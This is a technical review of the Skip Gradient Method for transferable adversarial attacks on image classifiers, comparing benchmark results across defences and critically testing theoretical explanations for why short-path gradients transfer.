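The 99.98% success rate reported for PGD with SGM against ResNet-152 looks wrong. PGD alone reached 54.54%, and SIA and RFA, which are much stronger attacks, reached only 93.22% and 97.29% with SGM. A rate of almost 100% is typical of an attack on the surrogate itself, so the images may have been generated on ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50.

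Without SGM, another attack, PI, had success rates within half a percentage point of PGD's on all ten targets. With SGM, PI reached 70.34% on ResNet-152 and 29.51% on SE154, while PGD reached 99.98% and 37.86%. PI's gain of 11 points on SE154 is therefore a better estimate of what SGM adds to a basic attack than PGD's gain of 20.

The results for two feature-based attacks, FIA and NAA, are also suspiciously similar. They differ by less than 0.4 points on every target, with and without SGM, whereas Xiaosen Wang's group found them almost ten points apart on VGG-16. The developers may have run the same attack twice, so these results should count as only one confirmation of SGM's benefit.

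### Several surrogates and targeted attacks

The developers next attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception v3 together, with γ at 0.8. Against SE154, SGM raised the success rate of PGD from 52.28% to 67.95%, RFA from 81.90% to 86.78% and SIA from 91.89% to 94.91%. Against ConViT-B, it added 7 to 10 percentage points to four of the five attacks. Some gains were tiny, such as SIA's rise from 90.56% to 90.78% against Inception v4.

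The fifth attack, MFAA, improved far more, from 61.70% to 90.32% on SE154. The developers highlight this result, but it is a poor guide to what SGM usually adds. Without SGM, MFAA did worse against SE154 with three surrogates than with ResNet-50 alone (67.88%). Something about combining the surrogates evidently weakened MFAA, and SGM may mostly have offset that loss.

The targeted attacks again used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ran for 300 steps. The Logit attack directly raises the surrogate's score for the chosen wrong class, and Logit-Margin also rescales the scores. CFM mixes the internal features of the image under attack with those of unaltered images.

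| Targeted attack | VGG16 | With SGM | SE154 | With SGM | ConViT-B | With SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 37.90% | 63.49% | 47.28% | 65.92% | 3.41% | 10.82% |
| Logit-Margin | 47.86% | 71.69% | 52.77% | 70.71% | 4.01% | 11.51% |
| CFM | 81.86% | 84.52% | 76.73% | 78.42% | 23.46% | 32.18% |

The gains for the two logit attacks are larger than most of the gains for untargeted attacks. They are also harder to explain as a side effect of damaging the image, since random damage would rarely make another network choose one particular class out of a thousand.

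CFM gained much less from SGM on the convolutional targets, and its higher starting point does not fully explain this. Against SE154, SGM removed 35% of Logit's failures but only 7% of CFM's. Mixing in clean features may already have much of the same effect as SGM. On ConViT-B, however, SGM still added almost nine points to CFM.

The paper's text does not match its table here. In the text, CFM improves from 39.02% to 47.10% on ConViT-B. The gain is about eight or nine points in both, but the success rate itself is uncertain.

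### Defended targets

The developers tested six defences. Three are adversarially trained networks. Fast-AT and CFA use ResNet-50, and RA uses a modified ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies noisy copies of the image. HGD and NRP try to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary network classifies the image.

| Defence | SIA | SIA with SGM | RFA | RFA with SGM |
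|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 22.26% | 23.68% | 21.70% | 23.51% |
| CFA | 12.27% | 15.32% | 9.40% | 13.13% |
| RA | 4.52% | 5.18% | 4.37% | 4.98% |
| RS | 65.03% | 65.80% | 59.60% | 64.89% |
| HGD | 32.09% | 40.62% | 23.48% | 40.42% |
| NRP | 67.04% | 70.41% | 64.12% | 64.74% |

Across the five attacks tested, SGM added between 0.5 and 4.2 points against the adversarially trained networks. These gains are small, given that the attacker's budget was four times the one used to train Fast-AT and CFA. In 2020, SGM added 19 points to PGD in attacks from ResNet-152 on an older adversarially trained Inception v3. Although the experiments used different surrogates and values of γ, the older result is probably a poor guide to SGM's gains against current adversarial training.

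HGD was much more vulnerable, with gains of 5 to 18 points. Its classifiers have no adversarial training, so any perturbation the denoiser fails to remove reaches networks much like the undefended targets.

The success rates against RS include images that it would misclassify without any attack, because the developers excluded only images that their surrogates misclassified. All five attacks scored between 59% and 69% against RS, with or without SGM, which suggests that such errors make up much of the total. The high rates therefore do not mean that the attacks defeated RS. The errors raise the rates both with and without SGM, so they do not create SGM's gains. If anything, they make the gains look smaller, because SGM cannot turn an existing error into a new success.

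The CFA results contain another apparent mistake. PGD and an attack called SMI-FRSM have identical rates and standard deviations without SGM (8.77%) and with it (10.98%), although they differ on every other defence. The CFA figures for at least one of the two attacks are therefore probably wrong.

### The 2026 benchmark

Xiaosen Wang's group ran about a hundred untargeted attacks under largely the same conditions. They used 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of size 1.6, and crafted the adversarial images on ResNet-50 unless an attack required something else. They tested these images on ResNet-50 itself, seven other undefended networks and five defences. SGM and most of the competing attacks included momentum, so comparing SGM with MI shows what SGM adds.

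SGM raised average success from 34.3% to 47.2% on the seven undefended networks, but only from 31.5% to 34.9% on the defences. Several of the targets are similar enough to those in the developers' tests to compare the gains. For the two undefended networks in the table below, both columns are for SGM added to MI. For the defences, the developers' column gives the range over their five attacks.

| Target | Gain in developers' tests | Gain in benchmark |
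|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 11.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Visformer | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 0.5 to 4.2 | 0.7 |
| RS | 0.6 to 5.3 | 1.2 |
| HGD | 4.7 to 17.8 | 7.4 |
| NRP | 0.6 to 4.4 | 5.8 |

The two groups agree well on the size of the effect, and the outside gains on undefended networks are even slightly larger. They disagree about how SGM compares with its rivals. These are the benchmark's results for attacks that change the surrogate or its gradients, with averages over all 13 networks and defences:

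| Attack from ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | HGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI alone | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 17.9% | 38.3% |
| SGM | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 25.3% | 46.5% |
| LinBP | 87.7% | 47.5% | 18.9% | 19.9% | 46.6% |
| MUP | 76.5% | 53.3% | 18.5% | 27.8% | 46.6% |
| IAA | 81.7% | 55.2% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 48.1% |
| BPA | 96.9% | 84.9% | 41.4% | 76.3% | 66.5% |
| LLTA | 96.6% | 83.8% | 45.7% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
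| DRA | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 93.2% | 86.4% |

MUP lost clearly to SGM in the developers' tests but is level with it in this benchmark. IAA was 23 points ahead of SGM on Inception v3 in the published results that Xu and colleagues collected for ResNet-152, but it is only nine points ahead here. LinBP beat SGM by an average of 23 points in Guo and colleagues' tests but only matches it here. It is still stronger on convolutional targets such as VGG-16 but weaker on some transformers, trailing by 11 points on PiT.

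The attacks that score well above SGM do more than reweight paths. BPA smooths the gradient, LLTA combines many gradients at each step, and DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training images more closely. SGM needs neither retraining nor extra gradients, so the averages leave out a large difference in computation. The benchmark paper recommends that future papers report how much computation each attack uses.

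Ghost networks averaged 43.9%, the lowest of the benchmark's ensemble attacks, but the comparison seems unfair. Most of the others used four different surrogates and scored close to 100% on all four. Ghost networks reached 99.3% on ResNet-50 but only 77.4% on VGG-16, which suggests that ResNet-50 was their only surrogate.

Ghost networks' 9.9% rate on Swin, a transformer, is probably an error too, because MI alone reached 28.1% and ghost networks beat MI on every other target except ResNet-50 itself. Without Swin, ghost networks and SGM have nearly equal averages of 46.7% and 46.9%.

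The benchmark has no results for SGM with a ViT surrogate. The attacks it ran from ViT were designed for transformers, and the best, LL2S, averaged 75.6% success. PNAPA, the closest to SGM, averaged 53.6%. It blocks all gradient through attention and limits the changes to randomly chosen patches. These averages are not comparable with those for ResNet-50, because they come from a different surrogate and include success on ViT itself.

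SGM's rank among all the attacks depends on what the attacks change. DI averaged 49.6%, slightly more than SGM, although SGM had beaten it on every separate target in 2020. SIA reached 71.1%, and OPS, which combines many image transformations with random noise, reached 91.2%. Xiaosen Wang's group warn against comparing different kinds of attack in this way, because an attacker can combine them. In the developers' tests, for example, adding SGM to SIA removed about a third of SIA's failures against SE154.

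### What the usual tests may overstate

Xiaosen Wang's group also identifies details that can distort results. Many papers test images stored as exact decimal values, but a real attacker usually has to save an image file, which rounds or compresses those values. Newer weights for the standard ResNets, trained with stronger data augmentation, make the networks harder to fool, so the group recommends using these weights.

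Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argue that the usual test can overstate transfer. That test uses an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, and it counts any wrong label as success. A change of this size may damage the image enough to confuse many networks, even if they share no particular weakness.

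They tested seven attacks, not including SGM, on 500 images that every network classified correctly. The averages below are for adversarial images crafted on ResNet-50 and tested on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B.

| Attack | Untargeted, budget 16 | Untargeted, budget 4 | Targeted, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
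| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

Transfer depends heavily on the test conditions, but these figures do not show that damage to the image causes most of the success at a budget of 16. A smaller budget weakens any attack, including one that exploits a weakness all the networks share. PGD fooled only 6.2% of the targets with the same budget of 16, so a large budget alone is not enough to make an attack transfer well.

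SGM still helps under two of the stricter conditions, small perturbation budgets and targeted attacks. When Yisen Wang's group varied the budget from 4 to 16, SGM's relative improvement over PGD stayed fairly steady. SGM also improved transfer to all five targets in Gubri and colleagues' test, which used a budget of about 4. In targeted attacks, SGM added 26 points to Logit on VGG16. However, the targeted evidence comes only from SGM's developers, and none of these studies tested SGM on targeted attacks with a small budget.

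The choice of surrogate can matter more than any of these methods. When Hanrui Wang and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained Swin-B, plain PGD fooled undefended networks on 78.5% of images on average. They take this to mean that the usual test is too easy. Another explanation is that adversarial training makes the surrogate's gradients point to features many networks use.

The RFA results support the second explanation. In the developers' tests, RFA's mildly robust surrogate reached 36.82% on ConViT-B, compared with 2.78% for PGD from the ordinary ResNet-50. Adding SGM to RFA gained almost 15 points more, so the two methods complement each other. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) implements more than 30 attacks in a common framework, TA-Bench, and gives advice on choosing surrogates and targets.

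Adversarial examples can fail to transfer even when the surrogate and target share an architecture. Hanrui Wang and colleagues crafted images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with a budget of 4. PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images, and none of the other six attacks exceeded 2.2%. SGM's small gains against adversarially trained targets fit this pattern. SGM changes the balance between an ordinary network's paths, but they all still use features learned without adversarial training.

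Attacks that retrain the surrogate or include a defence in it do much better. In the 2026 benchmark, DRA's retrained ResNet-50 reached 70.8% against the adversarially trained target, compared with 41.3% for SGM and 40.6% for MI alone. Hanrui Wang and colleagues put a purifier, which cleans the image before classification, in front of their surrogate and computed gradients through both. A simple PGD attack with a budget of only 4 then succeeded on 80.4% of images on average against eight other purifiers.

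## Theories of why short-path gradients transfer

The experiments show that reducing the residual gradient improves transfer, but not why. One explanation is that skip connections favour features that different networks share. Another is that reducing the residual gradient makes the surrogate behave like a group of shallower networks. Other explanations involve interactions between pixels, the distribution of real images, or noise in the gradient. Yisen Wang, one of SGM's developers, co-wrote the papers that apply the feature, interaction and distribution explanations to SGM, so those three are not independent of one another or of the method.

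### Shared low-level features

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information, which transfers better between networks. The early layers of an image classifier mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, and the later layers to patterns tied to particular classes. Skip connections carry the early features forward, so an attack that relies on them should disturb features that other networks also use. If they are right, very strong decay would fail because the attack loses too much information about the class.

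This fits the finding that transfer peaks at a γ of about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. But Wu and colleagues did not measure which features their attacks disturbed, and SGM weights a path only by how many modules it passes through, not by how early those modules are.

Short paths are low-level in the sense that the gradient passes through few learned layers on its way from the classifier to the image. When the gradient skips every residual module in one stage of a ResNet, the attack pushes each channel at the start of the stage in the direction that would raise the loss if the same channel were changed at the end of the stage. This can work only if a channel has a similar meaning in both places.

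Yisen Wang's group later looked for visual evidence using SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image to map the pixels that most affect a prediction. They compared DenseNet-121, DenseNet-201, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on four images that these networks classify with high confidence. The maps highlighted different regions, which the group offers as a reason ordinary adversarial examples transfer poorly. They then varied γ in DenseNet-121. As γ fell, the maps spread from small patches to larger parts of the image. The group interprets this as a shift from local features to global, more transferable ones.

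To connect the maps with transfer, they attacked the four images and measured how confident ResNet-50 remained in the true class. These are averages over five random seeds:

| γ | Image a | Image b | Image c | Image d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.84% | 19.71% | 0.48% | 41.35% |
| 0.9 | 15.94% | 21.92% | 0.18% | 13.09% |
| 0.8 | 3.62% | 10.79% | 0.04% | 11.46% |
| 0.7 | 1.93% | 5.86% | 0.02% | 0.40% |
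| 0.6 | 0.98% | 5.50% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 0.56% | 5.50% | 0.0002% | 0.00006% |

Confidence falls for every image, apart from one small rise for image b. However, the table covers only four images, and it mainly confirms that SGM transfers, which tests on thousands of images had already shown. Confidence in image c was already below half a percent without decay. The experiment does not show that the broader maps caused the fall.

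The maps may also have spread simply because the residual modules contributed less to the gradient. In DenseNet-121, as in ResNet-18, the gradient starts out almost even across the image and these modules add the local detail, so reducing their share will tend to spread the map, whether or not other networks use the same features.

Xu and colleagues' maps instead became more concentrated on the object. Their method also altered the convolutions and ReLUs, and they used a different mapping technique, so the results do not contradict each other outright. But an attack evidently does not need a broader map to transfer well. An edge is low-level but local, so "global" and "low-level" are different properties.

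### An ensemble of shallower networks

SGM's derivation starts from Veit and colleagues' view of a residual network as a collection of paths. Attacks on several surrogates at once usually transfer better than attacks on one, so perhaps decay makes a single surrogate act like an ensemble of many shallow networks. Neither of the two SGM papers includes a direct test of this, such as comparing the decayed gradient with that of a real ensemble of shallow networks.

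Decay makes the average path shorter and concentrates the weight on fewer members of the ensemble, without adding any. One way to count the effective number of paths is to square the sum of their weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights, which gives eight for eight equally weighted paths. In the three-block example where every f′ is 0.5, this gives 5.8 without decay and 3.2 with γ at 0.5. Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, the paths also share parameters and were trained together.

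The idea that shallowness itself helps has more support. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) reports 100-step attacks from surrogates of very different depths, with the usual budget of 16. AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights and VGG-16 has 16, and neither has skip connections.

| Surrogate and attack | SE154 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 |
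|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, PGD | 28.1% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| VGG-16, PGD | 55.7% | 40.3% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-34, PGD | 36.5% | 29.4% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-152, PGD | 40.4% | 26.0% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-152, SGM | 74.3% | 64.0% | 60.5% |

Ordinary attacks from VGG-16 transferred 14 to 22 points better than those from ResNet-152, and even AlexNet, a much less accurate network, matched ResNet-152 against Inception v3. But these networks differ in many ways besides depth, and the two ResNets, which are more alike, show no consistent advantage for the shallower one. ResNet-152 with SGM did far better than any of the shallow networks, so the short paths of a deep network must have something that a shallow network lacks, perhaps because they run through better-trained features.

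A cleaner test could use a network like the one Veit and colleagues trained with only 23 of its 54 modules active in each batch. If shallowness explains why SGM improves transfer, adversarial images crafted on such a network should transfer better than usual and gain less from SGM's gradient decay.

### Interactions between pixels

Xin Wang and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on game theory. They treat the parts of a perturbation as players in a team and ask how much each part depends on the others. A part, or unit, can be a single pixel value or a larger region. For a set S of units, the attack's score v(S) is

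v(S) = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the true class)

when the attacker applies only the units in S and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The scores are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

The interaction between units i and j is the extra effect of applying them together. For any set S of other units, it is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

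and the full measure averages this over the possible sets S, giving each size of set equal weight. Xin Wang and colleagues define it through Shapley values, which divide a team's total reward among its players according to their average contributions, but the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose that a perturbation has just two units, each of which raises the score by 1 on its own, while both together raise it by 3. Their interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A negative value would mean that the units get in each other's way.

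Calculating this for every pair is hopelessly slow, but the average over all pairs has a much simpler form. For n units it is

1/(n − 1) × the average over i of [v(all units) − v(all except i) − v(i alone) + v(none)]

Xin Wang and colleagues proved that, in attacks without the sign function, many small steps produce on average at least as much interaction as one large step. Because iterative attacks also transfer worse than one-step attacks, the researchers suggested that interactions reflect overfitting to the surrogate. For example, an edge-like pattern that works only when all its pixels are present may depend on a detail of one network.

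They tested this by crafting perturbations of equal size with many attack settings, using two ResNets and two DenseNets as surrogates. Perturbations from settings that produced more interaction on the surrogate did less damage to the target. The correlation held for each pair of surrogate and target, but they varied the attacker's objective and not the path weights, so the results are not direct evidence about SGM.

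They then added a penalty on interactions to the attack itself, measured over a grid of 16 by 16 regions to save computation. The table gives success rates against Inception v3:

| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with penalty | SGM | SGM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 29.4% | 56.4% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.0% | 53.6% | 64.0% | 69.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.5% | 62.4% | 64.6% | 77.4% |
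| DenseNet-201 | 44.4% | 59.8% | 72.0% | 82.0% |

The penalty provides better evidence than the correlation, because it lowers interactions directly and transfer improves. It improves transfer less when added to SGM than to PGD, as one would expect if SGM already lowers interactions. Xin Wang and colleagues measured lower interactions in SGM's perturbations than in PGD's.

However, SGM did better than the penalised attack in 25 of the 26 pairings of surrogate and target tested. If SGM worked only because it lowers interactions, penalising them directly should work about as well. The penalty may be imprecise because of the coarse grid, or SGM may lower interactions even further than the penalty does. If neither is true, SGM must also help in some other way.

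### The proofs for SGM and skip erosion

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* extended the theory in 2022, now scoring an attack by how much it raises the loss. The proofs assume cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, and approximate it to second order. They also assume that the perturbation hardly changes which ReLUs are on or off, and leave out the sign function and clipping.

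Under these assumptions, the interaction between units a and b is δₐHₐᵦδᵦ, where δₐ and δᵦ are the changes to the two units and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The total interaction is δᵀHδ, which measures how sharply the loss curves along the perturbation. Iterative attacks have a high total because the gradient grows fastest along strongly curved directions, so later steps move further in those directions. Along a direction with curvature λ, an attack of total strength β moves (e^βλ − 1)/βλ times as far in many tiny steps as in one large step. This ratio is 3.2 when βλ is 2, and the distances are equal when λ is 0.

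The paper links low interaction to transfer by way of the probabilities that a network gives to the wrong classes. Networks agree on the true class of most images but often differ on which class comes second. If a surrogate ranks "dog" second for a photograph of a cat, the attack pushes the image towards "dog", which may not fool a target that ranks "horse" second. An attack that raises the similar wrong classes more evenly avoids this problem. One of the paper's theorems shows that more balanced probabilities for the wrong classes lead to lower interactions, provided that the gradients of the class scores have the same length and are at right angles to one another.

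This reasoning does not explain SGM well. SGM does not alter the forward pass, so the surrogate's probabilities for a clean image are as balanced as before. SGM also greatly improves some targeted attacks, which push the image towards one class, so spreading the push over several classes cannot explain that improvement.

The 2022 paper has no separate proposition for SGM. It relies on the comparison with dropout and cites an earlier proof that dropout reduces interactions. But SGM's decay matches dropout only on average over many random deletions. A deeper problem is the assumption that every ReLU stays either on or off. This makes the class scores a linear function of the image, so all the curvature in the loss comes from converting the scores to probabilities. The analysis then gives no reason why the residual modules should cause more interaction than the skip connections.

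The argument for skip connection erosion is also indirect. With fixed ReLUs, the paper writes a ghost network's output as the ordinary output plus an error, which it treats as random noise with the same spread in every direction. It then treats this noise as equivalent to noise in the input image. A separate proposition shows that averaging over input noise lowers interactions for a single-step attack.

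Several steps here are doubtful. The paper expands the error but writes out only its smallest term, the product of every block's random deviation. With 16 blocks and deviations of at most 0.22, this product is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The larger terms, each with a single deviation, point in specific directions set by the network's weights, so the noise need not spread evenly. Assuming fixed ReLUs also makes the modules' derivatives the same in every ghost. Yet Li and colleagues' results suggest that ghosts help because their forward passes differ, and the most obvious effect of different forward passes is different derivatives.

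Even if all the proofs held, the theory would explain little about skip connections. It also covers momentum, smoothing, adversarial training and attacks on inner features, so it identifies a property that transferable perturbations may share regardless of the method used to produce them. It does not explain why reducing the residual gradient should produce that property.

### Alignment with the data distribution

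Another account is that an attack transfers when it makes an image unlike real images of its class. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) argues that different models all struggle with an image that has left its original distribution, and that moving the image into the distribution of another class should help targeted attacks. To measure this, Zhu, Sun and Li had already proposed AAI, the alignment between an attack's direction and the direction away from the data. Their attack IAA, which maximises AAI, also ended up giving less weight to the later residual modules, which indirectly supports the account.

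Yisen Wang's group tried to prove that SGM raises AAI. Their Proposition 1 concerns a network with two inputs, two outputs and one residual block:

ŷ = x + g(x)

The loss is the hinge loss, which for an image of class 1 is 1 − ŷ₁ when ŷ₁ is below 1 and zero otherwise. The first derivatives of g must have a combined size of at most 1. Its second derivatives with respect to a single input must be at least zero and no larger than the mixed second derivative with respect to both inputs. According to the proposition, if these conditions hold, some γ between 0 and 1 gives an AAI at least as high as that of the ordinary attack.

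In the proof, r is the first output of g, and a and b are its derivatives with respect to the two inputs. For an image of class 1, the SGM gradient is −(1 + γa, γb). As γ approaches 0, this becomes (−1, 0) for every image of the class. An attack that pushes every image in the same direction has an AAI of zero, so if the ordinary attack's AAI is negative, SGM has a higher AAI when γ is small enough.

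The proof therefore has to show that the ordinary attack's AAI is never positive, but it fails to. The main calculation uses one component of the random vector v where the other belongs, so it differentiates part of the gradient with respect to the wrong input. The inequality derived from this calculation is also false in some cases. For example, the conditions allow a = −0.5, b = 0.8 and a mixed second derivative twice the size of the others, but an expression that should be at most zero then comes to 0.06. Finally, the proof finds a range of suitable γ for each image and chooses a value from the union of these ranges, but a value that suits all the images must lie in their intersection.

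Correcting the slips does not rescue the proposition. Write P for 1 + γa, Q for γb, and r₁₁, r₁₂ and r₂₂ for the second derivatives of r. An image of class 1 then contributes

−γ(r₁₁Q² − 2r₁₂PQ + r₂₂P²) / (P² + Q²)^(3/2)

to the AAI. Now suppose that the images cluster around the point (0, 0), that the second output of g is zero, and that

r = 0.8x₂ + h(x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/2)

for some small positive h. This network meets every condition of the proposition. Near (0, 0), a is about 0 and b about 0.8, so an image of class 1 contributes about 0.74h with the ordinary gradient, 0.18h with γ at 0.5 and −0.07h with γ at 0.2. Images of class 2 contribute nothing, because they all have the same gradient direction. Every γ below 1 gives a lower AAI than the ordinary attack, so the proposition is false as stated.

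The argument would work if both outputs of g were convex (curving upwards in every direction). The bracket in the formula could then never be negative, so the ordinary attack's AAI would be at most zero, and whenever it was below zero, a small enough γ would improve on it. But under this condition, no γ does better than values close to 0, where the attack pushes all images of a class in the same direction. Real attacks transfer worse when γ is that small.

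The model is also too small to represent much of SGM. One block has only two paths, so the effect of path length cannot be separated from the effect of a particular module. The model also has no sign function and covers only a single step. Measuring AAI on a real surrogate at different values of γ would be more informative. If AAI explains SGM's success, it should peak near γ = 0.2 for ResNet-50.

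### Noise in long-path gradients

Residual networks also have smoother gradients than equally deep networks without skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2017 that in very deep plain networks, the gradients at nearby inputs are almost uncorrelated and resemble white noise. They called these "shattered gradients" and found that skip connections greatly slow the shattering. They studied training, so applying the idea to SGM is an inference.

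A module's derivative depends on which of its ReLUs are on, and a small change to the image switches some of them. The gradient along a path is a product of these derivatives, so it changes more easily when the path goes through more modules. Suppose each module's derivative has a correlation of 0.9 between two nearby images, and these correlations multiply. The gradient along a path through 11 modules, the average in Veit and colleagues' network, then has a correlation of 0.31. A γ of 0.5 shortens the average path to 6 modules and raises the correlation to 0.53, while a γ of 0.2 shortens it to 2.6 modules and raises the correlation to 0.76. Changes that depend on the exact state of the surrogate's ReLUs are unlikely to matter to another network, so steadier gradients should transfer better.

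Wu and colleagues come close to this idea when they discuss one-step attacks on the surrogate itself. As the budget rose from 4 to 16, FGSM became less successful, and SGM's advantage was largest in this range. FGSM also did worse on deeper surrogates. They suggest that deeper networks have a steeper loss, which makes the gradient a less reliable guide over a long step. But they attribute the skip gradient's greater reliability to its low-level information and do not measure how fast either gradient changes.

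The perturbation sizes also fit the noise account, since they suggest that SGM's steps agree with one another more often than PGD's. But agreement alone is not enough for good transfer, because momentum changed the image much more than SGM did and transferred less well.

The variance-reduced (VR) attack smooths the gradient without reweighting any paths. It averages the gradients of several copies of the image with random noise added. In Xin Wang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, VR beat SGM against four of the six targets, and the two were always within five points of each other. With ResNet-34, SGM led against six of seven targets, by up to 8.5 points. Removing noise can therefore work about as well as decay, at least with the deeper surrogate, where long paths should produce more noise.

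*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) discusses SGM alongside LinBP, which makes the backward pass more linear. In Guo and colleagues' tests, SGM raised the attack success rate by 13 points on its own but by only three when added to LinBP. This makes sense if the two methods remove much of the same noise. LinBP also left fewer failures for SGM to fix, but that explains only part of the difference, since SGM eliminated 22% of the failures on its own and only 14% of those that remained after LinBP.

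### Predictions for Inception, extreme decay and random erosion

Three earlier results help compare the accounts. SGM improves transfer from Inception v3, which has no skip connections. Transfer falls when γ gets close to 0. A single randomly eroded ghost network is a worse surrogate than the intact network, but ten ghosts used in turn are better. The table lists what each account predicts, though none of the papers derives all of these predictions.

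| Account | Inception v3 | γ near 0 | Random erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level features | Gain only if shorter branches carry more shared features | Worse transfer | No gain |
| Shallow ensemble | Gain | Worse transfer, as few paths keep any weight | Gain with many ghosts |
| Interactions | Gain, by analogy with dropout | Transfer keeps improving | Gain with many ghosts |
| Data distribution | No clear prediction | Transfer keeps improving, if g is convex | No clear prediction |
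| Gradient noise | Gain | Transfer keeps improving | Gain with many ghosts |
| Observed | Gain, with the best γ near 0.6 | Worse transfer | Gain with many ghosts, loss with one |

The Inception result, like the earlier path cuts, counts against any explanation that needs an exact copy of the input. Yisen Wang's group shrank the gradient once for every learned layer on a branch. They also tried shrinking it only once per branch, regardless of length, which worked much less well. This is expected, because shrinking all four branches equally leaves their relative weights unchanged. An account based on low-level features can explain this only by attributing the transfer to shorter branches, in which case the skip connection is just the shortest possible branch.

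The results near γ = 0 are the hardest for the theories about interactions, data distribution and noise to explain. A gradient that skips every module is very smooth, but it hardly depends on the image. Each theory therefore needs an added condition that the attack keep enough information about what the image contains. Wu and colleagues' theory already includes such a condition, but it does not specify how much information is enough, so it could not have predicted that ResNets do best at γ = 0.2 and DenseNets at γ = 0.5.

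Random erosion can improve transfer even though it leaves the average weight of every path unchanged, so neither shorter paths nor low-level features can explain the gain. Averaging can explain it, either by cancelling noise or by combining several slightly different networks. A single ghost network performs poorly, which is consistent with both explanations, because one random variant has nothing to average with and has also lost accuracy.

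Combining SGM with the VR attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, would help to separate the noise explanation from the others. If decay works mainly by removing noise, SGM should add less as the attacker averages over more copies. If long paths instead carry stable directions that only the surrogate uses, averaging will not remove them, and SGM should keep most of its advantage.
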